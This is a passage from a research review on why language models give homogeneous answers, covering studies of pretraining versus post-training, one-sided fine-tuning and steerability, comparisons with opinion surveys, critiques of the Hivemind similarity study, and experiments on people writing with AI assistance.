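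Rough arithmetic suggests why planting one sandwich metaphor is not enough. In a version of the experiment that updated all the model's weights, one planted river metaphor raised the river's share from 57% to 90%, multiplying its odds by about seven. Suppose the sandwich metaphor starts with a 1 in 100,000 chance and each planted copy also multiplies its odds by seven. One copy would raise the chance to 7 in 100,000, so the metaphor would be unlikely to appear in 100 answers. Five copies would raise the chance to about 14%, and seven to about 89%.

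The starting figure is invented, but Fortier and colleagues found a similar threshold. When they repeated the sandwich metaphor in the training data, the model adopted it after five to seven copies. Fine-tuning can therefore introduce a new favourite, which contradicts their summary that it can amplify convergence but not introduce it. It takes one example for the model to adopt a familiar image and several for an outlandish one. They reply that even one copy is a generous test, since models converge on many answers that never occur in their alignment data.

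Planting foods such as the sandwich also had an effect, even though no food ever appeared in the answers. When all the weights were updated, it lowered the favourite answer's share on every topic, by between 4 and 47 points. A few unusual examples may make a model less likely to give its usual answer, even if it never gives the answers in those examples.

Fortier and colleagues also tested three base models without fine-tuning them. Given the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: Time is", Llama 3.1 produced images ranging from a rubber band to a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same opening, the models' metaphors showed as little variety as a tuned model's. Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs.

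The convergence depended on the kind of text the model was continuing. After three well-known metaphors, 82% of Llama's completions compared time to a river. After three less conventional ones, built on a library, a garden and a kettle, 27% did, and 71% were spread over 26 other images.

These experiments cover one kind of request and five topics, and all the fine-tuning used one base model and a tiny dataset. Fortier and colleagues didn't trace the favourites to the pretraining text, and their preliminary analysis found that frequency in that text alone doesn't predict them. They suggest that Qwen3 may have needed less prompting to converge because its pretraining text contained conversations with earlier assistants. If so, some of what looks like a product of pretraining would come from older models' alignment.

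### Is pretraining or post-training responsible?

The two papers mostly answer different questions. Karouzos and colleagues measure how varied a model's answers are before and after each training stage, while Fortier and colleagues investigate where the surviving answers come from. A base model can imitate many kinds of writer, including a helpful assistant. It may tend to write that time is a river when it imitates an assistant, yet still produce varied metaphors overall because it seldom writes as one. SFT makes it write as an assistant every time, so variety falls steeply even though the preference for rivers was already there.

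An older experiment indicates how much of the sameness a prompt can bring out without further training. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the base model, the base model prompted with instructions and three sample exchanges, and the aligned chat model. They measured the share of words that two answers to the same question had in common. On a set of open-ended questions, the share was 11% for the base model, 24% for the prompted model and 34% for the chat model, so the prompt accounted for 13 of the 23 points between base and chat. On a set of controversial questions, the shares were 17%, 23% and 36%, and the prompt accounted for 6 of the 19 points. Word overlap is a crude measure that can rise just because answers get longer. Still, the figures suggest that prompting reveals a good part of the sameness and that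 training adds more.

Lake and colleagues also tried to make the base model reproduce the chat model's answers. When the prompt included similar questions with the chat model's answers and a summary of the answer to match, the closest of five attempts shared 33% of its words with the chat model's answer. Two answers from the chat model overlapped by 34%. Since the prompt supplied much of the content, this is evidence that the base model can write such answers, but it is little evidence of how often it would write them unprompted.

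Post-training also influences which metaphor a model uses most. When Fortier and colleagues prompted the Llama base model to write as an assistant, its most common metaphors were a time machine for nostalgia, a bridge for language and a light for hope. After their light fine-tuning, which mentioned none of these topics, the most common were a photograph for nostalgia, a map for language and a compass for hope. Olmo 3 changed in a similar way. The smaller base model most often described time as a thief, but time is a river in all the sample metaphors that Fortier and colleagues print from its tuned versions. Pretraining seems to make several metaphors likely, and later training helps determine which becomes most common.

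The papers do disagree about remedies. Karouzos and colleagues recommend broader SFT data, while Fortier and colleagues doubt that more varied data would solve the problem. Results for the Instruct models partly support both views. Broader data lifted their variety well above Think's after SFT, but they finished slightly lower, at 34% against 38%. Karouzos and colleagues accept that data affect when and how sharply variety falls, but may not raise its final level. They think raising that level requires changes to the training objective, while Fortier and colleagues suspect that no intervention after pretraining will be enough by itself.

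A prompt can evidently reduce the variety of a base model's answers. A direct test of whether this explains the loss would prompt the Olmo 3 base model to act as an assistant on all 15 tasks and measure the variety that remains. If it kept about as little as the finished assistants do, prompting alone could explain the loss, without any change to the model's weights. If it kept much more, post-training would account for most of the loss. Karouzos and colleagues ran only a partial test in the other direction, by making the post-trained Think models answer without their reasoning. Accuracy on the hardest mathematics and programming tasks fell by 32%, and almost no variety returned.

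Until someone runs the fuller test, the most defensible conclusion is that the familiar answers come largely from pretraining, and that post-training makes them the default and the alternatives rarer. This is enough to support critics who object to what chatbot users receive, since those users never interact with the base model. But it makes it less likely that a developer could restore variety just by leaving out one stage of alignment.

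### Several views in one longer answer

Lake and colleagues also defend aligned models against the criticism that their answers are too narrow. They argue that an aligned model drops unhelpful content and combines the useful points from many base-model answers into one longer answer. They describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, where different views appear across separate responses, to Overton pluralism, where one response gives all the reasonable answers.

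One of their tests used 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark. They sampled five answers per question from each model, and GPT-4 classified each answer as yes, no, both or neither. The base model usually picked a side. The chat model presented both sides much more often, and did so consistently from one answer to the next.

In another test, GPT-4 rated how helpful each base-model answer was and how much of its content the chat model's answer also covered. The content the chat model left out came mostly from unhelpful answers. Lake and colleagues concluded that alignment had suppressed little useful information. However, GPT-4 is itself an aligned model, so it may rate the kind of content that aligned models tend to include as more helpful.

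The defence works best for questions whose answers fit in a list. A user who asks about a disputed medical treatment may be better served by one survey of the arguments than by five confident, conflicting replies. The defence is weaker for creative writing, because one poem can't include the others the model might have written. Surveys can also leave out the same views each time, so that no user sees them.

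Similar answers are not always fuller ones. On the controversial questions, the Llama 2 chat model averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model, so it had enough room for several views. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged only 98 words, and its answers resembled each other even more than the chat model's. Lake and colleagues' evidence comes mostly from models with 7 billion parameters and from two sets of English questions, and they warn against assuming that language models will treat diverse viewpoints well in high-stakes settings. Their results also can't identify views missing from the base model.

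### Training a model to take one side

A narrow default does less harm if users can still get the other view by asking for it. In October 2026, Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a disagreement, then told them to take the other, to test whether users can do this. The design isolates a single one-sided pressure to make its effects easy to see, whereas deployed training combines many objectives and values.

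The researchers used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two possible actions. The questions cover six dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures, such as individualism versus collectivism and comfort with uncertainty versus a desire for structure. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model to favour one side and another copy to favour the other, for a total of 12 training runs per model. They left all questions about work and family out of the training data, along with a third of the rest, and tested the models on the questions they had left out.

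Each test question came in three forms. A neutral prompt measured the model's default answer. A steering prompt described one side's principle and told the model to follow it. A recognition prompt asked only which action matched a described principle. A question counted as steerable or recognized only if the model answered correctly for both sides. Random guessing would score about 25%, and a model that always chose the action it was trained on would score zero.

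The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1. The middle column follows SFT towards one side, and the last follows a later repair.

| Share of test questions | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Model follows both sides when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Model recognizes both sides' actions | 76% | 11% | 94% |

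Dierking and colleagues call the change in the first row default collapse, because answers to neutral prompts concentrated on one perspective. The second row shows a loss of steerability, which is how faithfully a model adopts a perspective when told to. Both changes carried over almost unchanged to the work and family questions, so the models had learned a general leaning as well as particular answers. Steerability fell quickly, from 88% to 27% after 48 training steps, roughly a tenth of one pass through the data.

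The loss was less severe when the researchers removed the two options and asked the models to respond in their own words. An AI judge rated each response from 1 to 7, where 7 meant full agreement with one side and 4 meant neutral. The default rating moved from 4.00 to 6.09 towards the trained side, although the models had trained only on multiple-choice questions. When told to argue the opposing side, the starting model scored 6.28 for following the instruction and the trained models scored 5.12. The trained models argued less strongly for the opposing side but still leaned towards it. The near-total loss in the table applies to choosing between two given options and does not show that the models could no longer express the opposing view.

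A model can also have a one-sided default without losing much steerability. With DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, the default became almost completely one-sided at every reward weight tested, but steerability stayed above 80% at β = 0.5 and fell below 25% at β = 20. At least in this set-up, a developer could have used a low reward weight to give the model a firm default and kept most of its ability to adapt.

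The RLHF experiments more closely resembled the problem of pooled disagreement. Dierking and colleagues trained some reward models on data in which the preference labels favored the minority side on a random 25% of questions. For every dimension, those reward models still scored the majority side's action higher on at least 83% of unseen questions. At the strongest pressure, β = 1,000, the language model chose the majority side by default on 93% of questions, compared with 92% after training on unanimous data, so the minority labels had almost no effect on the default. With a 55/45 split, the figure was 70%, because the majority side was hard for the reward models to learn.

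These RLHF figures are less reliable than the SFT figures. The evaluation compares the probabilities of the answer letters A and B, but at β = 1,000 the trained models put only 41% of their probability on the two letters combined. Longer one-sided training weakened steerability in both the letter choices and the written answers. In written answers, however, steerability ended at 4.31 with β = 10 and at 5.38 with β = 1,000, so the effect of the stronger pressure from a larger β is doubtful there. Each configuration was run only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

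### Failure to recognize the other view

On most questions where steering failed, the models also failed a test of whether they could recognize the answer the other side would choose. In a smaller group of cases, they recognized the answer but didn't give it when instructed to, which looks more like refusal. Dierking and colleagues conclude that the loss is mostly associated with an inability to identify the matching answer.

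"Inability" may be too strong. After SFT, recognition was 11%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the models usually chose the trained action whichever principle the prompt described. They may have learned to pick that action in any multiple-choice question, which would make them fail the recognition test even if they still understood both principles. Their written arguments for the opposing side also suggest this.

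Dierking and colleagues quickly repaired the collapsed Llama models, which also suggests that the knowledge had survived. They trained the models only on recognition questions, with correct answers for both sides. Steerability rose to 95%, although this training included no instructions to adopt a side. The models still defaulted to the trained side on 90% of questions. In written answers, compliance with steering instructions ended at 6.63, above its original 6.28. A developer may therefore be able to restore a model's ability to take up other views without giving up the default.

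The repair was incomplete. In one of the 12 runs, the model lost its default and afterwards chose the trained side on only 35% of questions. Across the written answers, 13% were malformed and were not scored. The recognition and steering prompts also have similar wording, so part of the improvement may be transfer between two nearly identical tasks.

The link between recognizing a view and adopting it was less clear in survey data. The researchers repeated the SFT experiment with political questions from the Pew Research Center on which majorities of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagree. Before this training, Llama 3.1 already gave the liberal majority's answer to 82% of the test questions. After one-sided training, steerability fell from 46% to 31%, while recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Since the models got better at matching answers to groups, a failure of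 recognition can't explain why they became harder to steer on these questions. Recognition training still helped, raising steerability to 66%.

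## Measurements of released models: similar answers and missing viewpoints

Critics and sceptics have both found in their measurements that released models repeat themselves heavily on open-ended requests. They disagree about whether this repetition is unusual, because hardly anyone has collected human answers to the same requests. Surveys of opinions and values record people's answers, so researchers can use them to compare models with people more directly.

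### How the Hivemind study measured similarity

Jiang and colleagues wanted to test models on real requests, so they took 37,426 short English messages from WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o sorted these by whether they allowed one valid answer or several. The 26,070 open-ended requests, which allowed several, make up the Infinity-Chat dataset. About 58% of them ask for creative content and 15% for help with brainstorming, and a request can belong to more than one category.

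For the similarity tests, the researchers picked 100 of these requests and sampled 50 answers to each from every model. They used an embedding model to represent the meaning of each answer as a point, then scored pairs of answers by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Randomly paired answers, nearly all to different requests, scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

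Changing how the software draws tokens helped little. The researchers tried min-p sampling, which sets a cut-off for unlikely tokens according to the model's confidence, and raised the temperature to 2. Even then, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8.

Different models sometimes used the same words. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a self-help page, though this is less surprising because they come from the same company. Of the 1,250 answers to each request, 50 from each of 25 models, the 50 most similar came from about eight models on average.

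The study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. The answers from 25 models formed two groups on a two-dimensional plot of their embeddings, a large one around "time is a river" and a small one around "time is a weaver".

### Answers that divide the raters

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the models that score answers can recognize several good answers to one request. They compared the scores of 56 language models, six reward models and four AI judges with 18,750 human quality ratings and 12,500 human choices between pairs of answers. All three kinds of model matched human judgments less closely when raters disagreed or when the answers were of similar quality.

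The researchers argue that a reward model may give different scores to answers that people like equally, and that training then favors the higher-scoring one too much, as the theory of reward optimization would predict.

However, some of the drop would occur even with a good reward model. When answers are similar in quality, their human ratings vary little, so any correlation with those ratings tends to fall. The average of 25 ratings is also less precise when raters disagree. A fairer test would split the raters in two and check whether one half's ratings predict the other half's average much better than the reward model does.

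### The missing null comparison

Schaeffer and colleagues object that randomly paired answers are too weak a baseline for the similarity expected without convergence. A blurb for an invented religion and an essay on doubling the oxygen in the air share neither topic nor vocabulary, so almost any writer who stays on topic will produce answers more alike than these two.

For their stricter comparison, they used two methods to find pairs of answers with different ideas. In one, they grouped answers by their embeddings. In the other, the language model Claude Fable 5 read each answer and labeled its main idea. The table compares these pairs with the Hivemind study's pairs under min-p sampling.

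| Pairs of answers to the same request | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, according to a language model's labels | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, according to embedding groups | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs in the Hivemind study | 81% | 61% |

Two answers can therefore score above 0.8 even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. But the original pairs score that high far more often, so the similarity comes from the models repeating ideas as well as from shared topic and format.

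This comparison still can't show that models repeat ideas more than people do, because it assumes that nobody repeats anyone else. Human writers would also repeat one another's ideas, such as the image of time as a river, which has been common since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them. They also point out that their pairs of answers with different ideas all come from models. If models share a style that makes different ideas look alike, the similarity expected under this stricter null comparison would be too high.

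The finding about eight models also lacks a human comparison, since nobody knows how many writers the 50 most similar answers would come from if 25 people wrote independently. Those answers would all come from one model if every model had its own way of answering, and from about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer, so eight lies between the two limits.

### One dominant metaphor

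Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the metaphor test with 15 mostly newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, using time and 11 other topics. They found no two-cluster structure. Three clustering methods applied to the full embeddings each found more than two groups on every topic. A two-dimensional plot of the data can make answers look more tightly grouped than they are, because it shows only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings.

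They then had a language model record what each of 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. These figures overlap because 132 answers listed several metaphors. Of the 617 answers that gave only one, 85% compared time to a river. The researchers also labelled answers from 43 of the original study's models, where a river appeared in 90% and weaving in 3%.

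The original description was wrong, but the corrected one shows that answers to this request are more concentrated, since one image dominates instead of two. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this but add that time is an unusually favourable example for the Hivemind claim, because a single model's answers varied less on time than on any other topic they tried. They also think the rarer metaphors matter for choosing a remedy, because if a model already produces alternatives occasionally, changing the prompt might bring out more of them.

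### What a different prompt can do

Jiang and colleagues took the failure of min-p sampling as a reason to look for solutions in training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about other remedies. They also cite a reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's developers. The reanalysis found no sign that min-p increases diversity.

One of five reworded prompts told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With this prompt, the answers from all 15 models spread across nearly three times as many independent directions in the embedding space. Among answers that a language model could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings.

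The effective number of different ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of answers the labeller couldn't classify roughly doubled. The researchers also didn't check whether the new metaphors were any good. Their results show that a prompt can make a model give its most common answer less often, but not that it gives users more good ideas to choose from. A company could still add such an instruction to its product, so users wouldn't have to write it themselves.

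The repetition within models is well supported, since the newer models had an average similarity of 0.805 on the metaphor prompts, in line with the original study. Schaeffer and colleagues are right, however, that nobody has shown it to be greater than the repetition among people. Jiang and colleagues also wrote a more cautious version of their paper than the one their critics quote. In it, they call the random pairs only a reference for the scale and describe changes at the time of use as an important part of the solution, so the two groups may be closer on remedies than the exchange suggests.

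### Counting facts, names and proofs

Some researchers avoid similarity thresholds by counting what the answers contain. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics. Another model split the 1.7 million answers into about 70 million factual claims, and software grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

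Their measure, Hill-Shannon diversity, is the number of equally common claims that would give the same spread. Two claims that each appear half the time score 2. If one appears 90% of the time and the other 10%, they score 1.4. For comparison, the researchers processed up to 40 pages from a Google search on each topic in the same way.

No model's claims were as varied as those in the search results. The best model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621, against 3,110 for search. Models that answered from their training averaged about 940, and giving them passages from web pages raised this to about 1,600. In every family except Qwen, newer models generally made more varied claims than older ones. Small models made more varied claims than large ones. Wright and colleagues suggest this may be because large models memorize more.

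Unlike the Hivemind study, this study includes a comparison with text from outside the models. But 40 web pages have many authors, so it compares many writers with one model. The measure also counts false claims, so a model can score higher by inventing facts. That might explain part of the advantage of small models. Wright and colleagues say that diversity should be considered alongside accuracy and relevance.

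To see whose knowledge the models draw on, the researchers also matched the models' claims about country-specific topics to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The answers reflected the English articles significantly more for five of the eight countries, and the local-language articles significantly more for none. This is partly unsurprising because the requests were in English, but it still means that an English speaker who asks about another country's history will mostly get the version found in English-language sources.

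*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) measures how many of the known valid answers to a question a model gives. Models asked repeatedly to write about a famous physicist named about 6% of the physicists on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. Across several professions, ten models together named between 2% and 24% of the people on the corresponding lists. Models asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many primes kept giving Euclid's proof, although mathematicians have published at least 200 proofs.

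The models could give many of the missing names when asked for more. Ten answers to an ordinary prompt contained between 1.9 and 4 different valid names, depending on the model. When the researchers kept asking for someone else, the median model gave more than 80 additional names across the prompts. Asking for several people at once added 51. Different models also favoured different people, which is evidence against all models narrowing in the same direction. A Wikipedia list is a demanding standard, because few people could name even 6% of it, and many would also choose Einstein if asked to write about a famous physicist.

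### Comparing a model with a survey

Opinion surveys provide human answers to compare with a model's, which studies of creative requests usually lack. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. It contains 1,506 multiple-choice questions and the share of people who chose each answer. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) describes GlobalOpinionQA, by Durmus and colleagues, as extending this approach to other cultures. Researchers measure the probability a model gives each option, or sample many answers, and compare the resulting distribution with that of the surveyed population. *PERSPECTRA* summarizes the early findings as showing that RLHF concentrates probability on a few answers.

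The standard here is distributional pluralism. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define a model as distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give each answer as the population it is meant to represent. They recommend comparing whole distributions because an average can hide disagreement.

For example, *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) includes the full text of an OpinionQA question about what priority the federal government should give to increasing spending on education. The first row of the table shows the survey result, the second shows an invented model that nearly always picks the most popular answer, and the third shows a guess spread equally across the answers.

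| | Top priority | Important, not top | Lower priority | Should not be done | Total variation distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 53.8% | 34.0% | 8.2% | 3.9% | – | – |
| Concentrated model | 97% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Even guess | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.38 | 0.88 |

Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. For the concentrated model, 43% of answers would have to move from "top priority" to other options. Wasserstein distance also counts how many steps along the scale each answer has to move, so moving an answer from "top priority" to "should not be done" adds three times as much to the distance as moving it to the next option.

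The concentrated model picks the public's favourite answer, so it would score perfectly on a test that checks only the most common answer. But it gives almost no probability to the answers chosen by the other 46% of people. The even guess includes everyone's answers, but in the wrong proportions. It does better than the concentrated model on total variation and worse on Wasserstein distance, so a study's conclusion can depend on which measure it uses.

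In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) used both measures to compare three base models with their post-trained versions. They tested the models in two ways on 59 Pew questions about the economy. In one, each model answered many times in its own words as a survey participant, and an AI judge matched the answers to the survey options. In the other, the model was given the options and estimated what percentage of people would choose each. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real survey results, where lower is better. Giving every option the same percentage scores 0.27.

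| Model | Base, answering as participants | Post-trained, answering as participants | Base, estimating percentages | Post-trained, estimating percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

When answering as participants, every post-trained model gave answers further from the public's than its base model did, even with the temperature raised to 1.5 to encourage variety. When estimating percentages, two of the three post-trained models did better than their base versions. Post-training evidently had not removed the models' knowledge that people disagree, and may have made it easier for them to state. *Speak vs. Know (2026)* reports a similar difference on questions from the World Values Survey, where the percentages a model gave when asked were closer to human opinion than the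 probabilities behind its own answers.

The base models were not very good substitutes for the public. On total variation, they did about as well as guessing an even split across the answer options, though they did clearly better on Wasserstein distance. They reproduced more of the pattern of differences between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, than the post-trained models did, but made the differences about 30% too small. The post-trained models made them about twice as large as they really are, so telling such a model to speak for a group can exaggerate how that group differs from others.

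### Values in everyday answers

Few people ask a chatbot to fill in an opinion poll. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for values missing from chatbots' answers to everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing. They wrote 60 requests and prepared three answers to each, two from opposite ends of a scale of values and one balanced. Most requests concerned two scales that researchers have drawn from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy.

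The researchers recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 requests and, for each, chose among the three prepared answers and an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3. People within every country differed widely, and their average choices centred near the balanced answer. The researchers then let 21 models answer freely and had GPT-4o judge where each answer fell on the two scales. In English, nearly every model's average was on the secular side of one scale and the self-expression side of the other.

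The paper reports that the models' answers align with only 41% of human preferences. This figure is the share of people who scored at or above the lowest model score on each of the two value scales. It doesn't mean that people would dislike 59% of the answers.

The variety among people is probably overstated as well. If the requests divided evenly between the two scales, each person made only about seven choices on each. Someone who picked at random among the three prepared answers would typically land about 0.15 from the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 1, so part of the spread is chance. The main analysis also leaves out every case in which someone preferred the Llama answer. Including these cases, in which people liked what a model already writes, might bring people and models closer together. But chance can't explain why all 21 models lean the same way.

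The leaning was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. Asking for variety also made these values more common. When the researchers sampled four answers to the same request, a traditional answer appeared in 15% of the sets and a survival answer in 30%. When they instead asked a model to write four answers that "represent diverse values", these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

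This matters for training because raters can choose only between the answers they see. Suppose a grieving user would like an answer that draws on faith, but the model offers four secular ones. The preference data will record which secular answer raters liked best, but not that some of them wanted a religious one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that standard alignment methods struggled to learn traditional or survival preferences from existing data, even when the answers came from 21 models. The methods did much better with sets of answers that one model had written to be diverse. The researchers used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

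Default alignment can therefore lose a minority preference in two ways. The majority may outvote it when ratings are pooled, as the theory of reward optimization predicts, or the raters may never get a chance to express it. A fairer way of combining ratings would solve only the first problem.

### What multiple-choice surveys miss

A survey makes a model choose one option, but in conversation it can lay out several views, ask what the user has in mind or decline to take a side. The hypothetical model that picks "top priority" 97% of the time might still summarize the arguments fairly when a user asks about education spending. Another model might match the public perfectly on the survey but make the same case in every essay. Multiple-choice answers also can't show which arguments a model never mentions, whom it quotes or which side it presents as normal.

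The order and labels of the options can change a model's answer, so Grief-Albert and colleagues had models answer in their own words. A judge then had to match each answer to an option, and the judge's matches agreed only moderately well with a human expert's.

Scoring each question separately doesn't measure which opinions people hold together. Suppose half the public supports both higher taxes and more spending and the other half opposes both. A model that independently supports or opposes each with equal probability matches the public's split on each question, but half the time it gives a pair of answers that nobody holds. *Beyond Marginal Distributions (2026)* examines correlations between answers, but notes that building them from demographic groups loses some information about how opinions are distributed. It also says researchers keep using multiple choice because the answers are easy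 to encode and compare and large surveys already exist.

Matching people's answers on one set of questions also doesn't guarantee variety on other tasks. Jo trained a small Llama model on answers to *Family Feud*, a game show that asks 100 people questions such as what they read besides books. The model's answers moved closer to the public's, but it lost its creative abilities on other tasks.

### Why released models can't show the cause

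Almost every model in these comparisons had already gone through post-training. Two assistants may answer alike because their developers used similar preference data, because they learned from the same websites, or because one learned from text the other generated. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination from AI-generated text as possible explanations but don't determine the cause. Wright and colleagues found more varied claims in newer models, but this trend can't be attributed to either pretraining or post-training because developers change both between versions.

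Comparing a model with its own base version removes many of these differences, but companies don't release the base versions of their most advanced models, so researchers have to use smaller open ones. In the comparison by Grief-Albert and colleagues, the prompts also differed. The base models continued an interview transcript, while the post-trained models followed an instruction to act as a participant. This may explain part of the gap, since wording that makes a base model write like an assistant can narrow its answers without any further training.

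Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-training may confine a model to one assistant character, so that it answers as an assistant pretending to be a Republican or a Protestant. They acknowledge a simpler explanation, that post-training just makes the model's output less random. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations or show which stage of post-training is responsible.

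## Studies of people who write and think with these models

People's essays resemble one another slightly more when they write with a feedback-tuned model than when they write alone. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) reports the experiment that comes closest to isolating alignment, in which writing with a base model had no detectable effect. The models used are now very old, but none of the later experiments described below includes a base model.

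### A base model against a tuned one

Padmakumar and He hired 38 native English speakers through the freelance marketplace Upwork, all with some experience of writing or copyediting. The writers produced 300 argumentative essays on ten questions from a New York Times series for students, such as what is most important to learn at school. In each session, a writer completed three essays on different questions: one alone, one with the base model davinci and one with the feedback-tuned text-davinci-003. When working with a model, the writer could press Tab to see five possible continuations, then accept, edit or ignore them. Writers had to request suggestions at least five times per essay.

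Participants accepted suggestions from both models about 70% of the time. The base model supplied 36% of the text in essays written with it and the tuned model 32%, so heavier use of the tuned model can't explain the results.

To compare what the essays argued, the researchers had another language model summarize each one as a list of key points. They then measured how much wording the lists shared and grouped similar points to count how many were unique.

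| | Alone | With base model | With tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of key points between essays (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Unique key points, strict matching | 94% | 93% | 88% |
| Unique key points, loose matching | 54% | 51% | 49% |
| Five-word phrases that repeat another | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.3% |

The tuned model raised the similarity of key points by 8% and the base model by 3%, and only the tuned model's increase was statistically significant. This doesn't show that base models are harmless. With loose matching, the base model cut the share of unique points by 2.9 percentage points, more than half of the tuned model's 4.9. The significance test for similarity also understates the uncertainty, because it treats the essays' scores as independent even though each writer produced about eight essays and each score depends on the other essays on the same question.

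The extra similarity was mainly in the text that writers took from the tuned model, which often echoed the question, as in "selfish to pursue risky sports". The tuned model's five suggestions overlapped with one another almost twice as much as the base model's (0.20 against 0.11). The phrases that people typed themselves were about as varied with either model as without one, and the key points they contributed were no more alike with the tuned model than with the base model.

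Even this design doesn't completely isolate the effect of alignment, because the two models may differ in more than their feedback tuning. The experiment also ran between March and July 2023, with models that continued a writer's text instead of chatting, so the size of the effect may be quite different with current assistants.

### Three causes that multiply

Writers' work can become more alike because they share a tool, because they accept its suggestions, or because alignment has made those suggestions repetitive. An invented example shows how these causes combine. Suppose two people who write alone make the same main point 5% of the time, while two suggestions from a tuned model make the same point 40% of the time. Each writer takes the main point from the model in 40% of essays, and a model's point matches a person's own point 5% of the time. Two writers will then make the same point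 with probability

0.4² × 40% + (1 − 0.4²) × 5% = 10.6%

The increase over writing alone is 5.6 percentage points. More generally, it equals

chance that both use the same model × (share of suggestions accepted)² × (model's repetition − people's repetition)

If the shared model repeated itself only 10% of the time, as a base model might, the increase would be 0.8 points. If writers kept the tuned model but accepted half as many suggestions, it would be 1.4 points. It would also be 1.4 points if they divided evenly among four tuned models, assuming that different models repeat each other no more than people do.

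Because the causes multiply, removing any one of them would remove the whole increase in similarity, so it makes little sense to assign each one a share. But we can ask which causes differ between two groups in an experiment. In Padmakumar and He's study, the writers within each assisted group all used the same model, and the two groups accepted suggestions at nearly the same rate, so the difference between the groups mainly reflects how repetitive the suggestions were.

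Having people use different models does less to preserve diversity if those models give similar answers. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Wenger and Kenett in which 22 chatbots gave more similar answers to verbal creativity tests than 102 people did.

### Individual gains and collective similarity

In 2024 Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write a short story for young adults. Some worked alone, and others could get story ideas from GPT-4. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had used AI. Stories written with AI ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness, and the least creative writers gained the most. But the assisted stories were more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone.

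These results are compatible because people rate the novelty of each story separately. A reader may find a plot fresh the first time but tiresome after seeing it in ten other stories. A writer also has little reason to give up the tool, since the writer benefits from it and the repetition is a problem for everyone who reads widely.

Other studies find similar individual gains, though the size of the gains is uncertain. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, reviewed 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found that people working with AI outperformed people working without it by 0.27 standard deviations on creative tasks. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, another meta-analysis, puts the gain at 0.54, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.81. It found larger gains for non-experts than for experts and signs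 that studies with weak results may have gone unpublished.

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), the most focused review of similarity, combined 61 results from 19 studies. The average increase in similarity with AI was small by the usual conventions, at 0.334 standard deviations according to *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026). If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random score from the AI group would show more similarity than a random score from the unaided group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. The result held up in checks for publication bias.

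Holzner and colleagues found a much larger loss of idea diversity, at 0.86 standard deviations. On the same assumption, that corresponds to about 73%. The two reviews cover different studies, and their results are also hard to compare because a standard deviation depends on how widely scores vary in a particular experiment. The same change in the ideas can look large on one similarity measure and small on another. Both reviews found a loss of diversity, but neither number measures how many ideas a group would lose.

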